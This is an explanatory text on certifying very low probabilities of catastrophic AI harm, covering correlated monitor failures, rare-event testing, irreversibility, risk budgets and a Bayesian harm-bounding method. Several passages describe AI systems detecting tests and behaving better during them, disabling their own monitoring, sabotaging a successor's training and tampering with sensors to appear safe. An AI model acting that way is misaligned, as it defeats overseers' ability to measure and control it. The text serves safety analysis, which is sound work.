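Backups made from the same model are less useful than they seem because they can share flaws. Suppose a disaster requires an AI agent and two monitors to fail together, and each fails once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion cases. But if 1% of the agent's failures come from a flaw that also disables both monitors, this happens at least once in 100,000 cases, or 10,000 times as often. The FAA asks manufacturers to look for such common causes, including design errors and maintenance mistakes, before they multiply probabilities.

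Shared flaws also weaken test evidence. If a certain date triggers dangerous behaviour in every copy, testing a million copies before that date provides no information about how they will behave on it.

### Testing for one in a million and beyond

By the 3/n rule, certifying a violation probability of at most one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million independent trials without a violation. If one violation occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million. Certifying the limit of 10⁻¹³ per use would take about 30 trillion trials without a violation. If each trial takes a minute and 1,000 run in parallel, three million trials take 50 hours and 30 trillion trials take about 57,000 years.

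The trials must also represent real use, including attacks. A model that detects a test may behave better during it than in deployment, and Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

The same calculation applies to aviation. Showing by testing alone that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead estimate the failure rates of components and calculate how combinations of failures could cause a catastrophe. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems because nobody can list all their states, so it also relies on disciplined design and checking. Neural networks are harder to divide into parts whose failure rates can be measured separately.

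Several statistical methods can reach rarer events with fewer trials, but each adds an assumption:

- Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose one request in 100,000 is of a dangerous type, and 1,000 tests of that type produce 100 harmful answers. This type then contributes about one harmful answer per million requests. The estimate requires knowing how common the type is and leaves out any dangerous type the designer has not thought of.
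- Multilevel splitting divides the path to disaster into stages. If a tenth of runs pass from each of six stages to the next, and the last leads to disaster, the overall probability is one in a million. By saving the runs that reach each stage and restarting from there, a simulator can estimate this with 1,000 runs per stage, or 6,000 in total. The method can miss a route that skips the intermediate stages.
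- Extreme-value methods fit a curve to the worst recorded outcomes and extend it. Suppose one episode in 1,000 costs more than 100 points, and these episodes exceed 100 by an average of 100 points. If the tail shrinks exponentially, the chance of a cost above 1,000 is about one in eight million. If the chance of exceeding x shrinks like 1/x², it is one in 100,000, about 80 times as high. With only ten such episodes on record, a designer could hardly tell the two curves apart.

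Extrapolation is most credible when severe events are larger versions of recorded mild ones, as with floods. It is much less credible when a catastrophe would have a different cause. For example, a record of small coding mistakes is little help in predicting whether an agent would disable its own monitoring. These methods can therefore help to compare designs or estimate the risk from a known route, but they cannot certify a probability of 10⁻¹³ for an AI system's behaviour as a whole. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists unanswered questions in the quantitative modelling of AI risk, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts.

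When a manufacturer cannot validate a critical assumption, the FAA advises being more conservative or showing that the conclusion holds across the plausible range. A designer applying this advice to AI would rely less on the estimated probability and more on limiting what the system can do, for example by withholding access to dangerous equipment.

### What irreversibility changes

Some of the methods described earlier, such as Lagrange multipliers and adaptive conformal prediction, become stricter only after failures. If the failure is an irreversible catastrophe, the correction comes too late. The designer has to learn instead from near misses, simulations and smaller failures, which may have different causes than a catastrophe would.

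Irreversibility also makes waiting more valuable. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of being safe and producing a benefit of 100, and a 1% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 5,000. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 49. A year's research would reveal whether the system is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 90, so waiting has an expected value of 0.99 × 90 = 89.1. If the designer could reverse the harm after losing only 100, deploying now would have an expected value of 98 and would be better than waiting.

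In this example, waiting is better as long as the research would detect a dangerous system at least one time in five. But if nothing is learned during the delay, it only reduces the benefit. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if patients die before a treatment becomes available. Anthropic's argument about competitors is another objection, because one company cannot preserve the option to avoid a catastrophe by waiting if another company goes ahead.

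A limit on irreversible harm also has to cover the whole period of exposure. A 1% risk each year adds up to about 39% over 50 years. One solution is a cumulative risk budget. With a lifetime limit of one in 10,000, for example, a designer could allow half of it in the first year, a quarter in the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds the limit. A year without disaster does not restore the risk already used, because otherwise the designer could take the same risk every year.

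The budget should also cover successive models and different developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that many companies judge marginal risk, the increase over a baseline, and that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is always the latest model on the market, 20 releases that each add 0.1 percentage points of risk can add two points in total, even though each release looks acceptable on its own. Ten companies that each use up a limit of one in 10,000 together expose the public to a risk of up to one in 1,000.

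Staying within a cumulative risk budget does not justify short periods of extreme danger. A 1998 advisory letter to the NRC noted that the agency's goals are annual averages and suggested a separate limit for temporary reactor configurations with much higher risk. ONR also tells inspectors not to accept a justification that relies solely on numerical estimates or on averaging the risk over a longer period. A designer can likewise limit both the total risk and the risk of any single action.

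Harm can become irreversible well before any damage is visible. Anthropic's policy addresses sabotage by AI systems that would irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, for example by manipulating how a company trains its next model. The sabotage might not hurt anyone on the day it happens. The constraint should therefore count the loss of control as the violation, just as a viability method treats a car as doomed once it can no longer stop before the wall.

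### Bounding harm across plausible hypotheses

A designer who cannot test for rare harm may still have several theories of how the world works, each with its own prediction. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose blocking an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. Each theory starts with a prior plausibility, and Bayesian updating then raises or lowers it according to how well the theory predicts the data. Suppose three theories remain:

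| Theory | Plausibility given the data | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.001% |
| B | 25% | 0.01% |
| C | 5% | 20% |

The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is about 1%. If theory C is true, this average is far too low. Bengio and colleagues instead do the following:

1. Rank the theories from most to least plausible.
2. Keep a theory if its plausibility is at least a chosen fraction of the combined plausibility of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
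3. Take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.
4. Block the action if that figure exceeds δ.

If the fraction is 10%, theory C is excluded and the bound is 0.01%, which is less cautious than the average. If it is 4%, theory C is included and the bound is 20%. The choice of fraction can therefore matter more than the choice of δ.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if the fraction is smaller than η times the true theory's prior plausibility, the true theory remains in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − η. As long as it does, the bound is never below the true probability of harm. The guarantee holds because, when data come from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's plausibility does not rise on average, so the chance that its plausibility ever falls below η times its starting value is at most η. The observations need not be independent, so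 the guarantee can hold even when the system's own actions change the data. They also prove a simpler bound for independent data, but it holds only after an unspecified number of observations.

A simulation tested the idea on a machine with ten levers. An agent chose levers to earn rewards, but the machine exploded if a single reward was too high. The agent had to consider up to 1,024 theories of how rewards depended on a lever's features, all equally plausible at the start. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and each setting had 10,000 episodes.

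With a very small fraction, the method blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With a fraction close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. In between, it performed much like a rule based on the average prediction, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. For a guarantee with η = 5%, the fraction would have to be below 0.005%, in the cautious range. Even a rule based on the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that limit have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

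As with any certificate, a tiny δ offers little protection unless η is tiny too. Suppose the designer wants η to be one in 10,000 and the true theory has a prior plausibility of one in a billion. The fraction must then be below 10⁻¹³, so a theory can still rule out an action after the data have made it extremely implausible. If nobody included the true theory, its prior plausibility is zero and the guarantee fails.

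Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour could limit this overcaution. Calculating the plausibility of realistic theories and finding the most cautious one are also unsolved problems. A neural network could approximate both, but its errors would weaken the bound, and an agent might learn to choose actions whose harm the network underestimates.

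The record of harm can also be wrong. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts only the harm that sensors record. While the sensors work, no data can distinguish the two. Once an agent has tampered with the sensors, the data favour the second theory, under which the agent looks safe. If the fraction is small enough, the set is very likely to contain both theories until the first act of tampering. The method can then block that act if the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harm.
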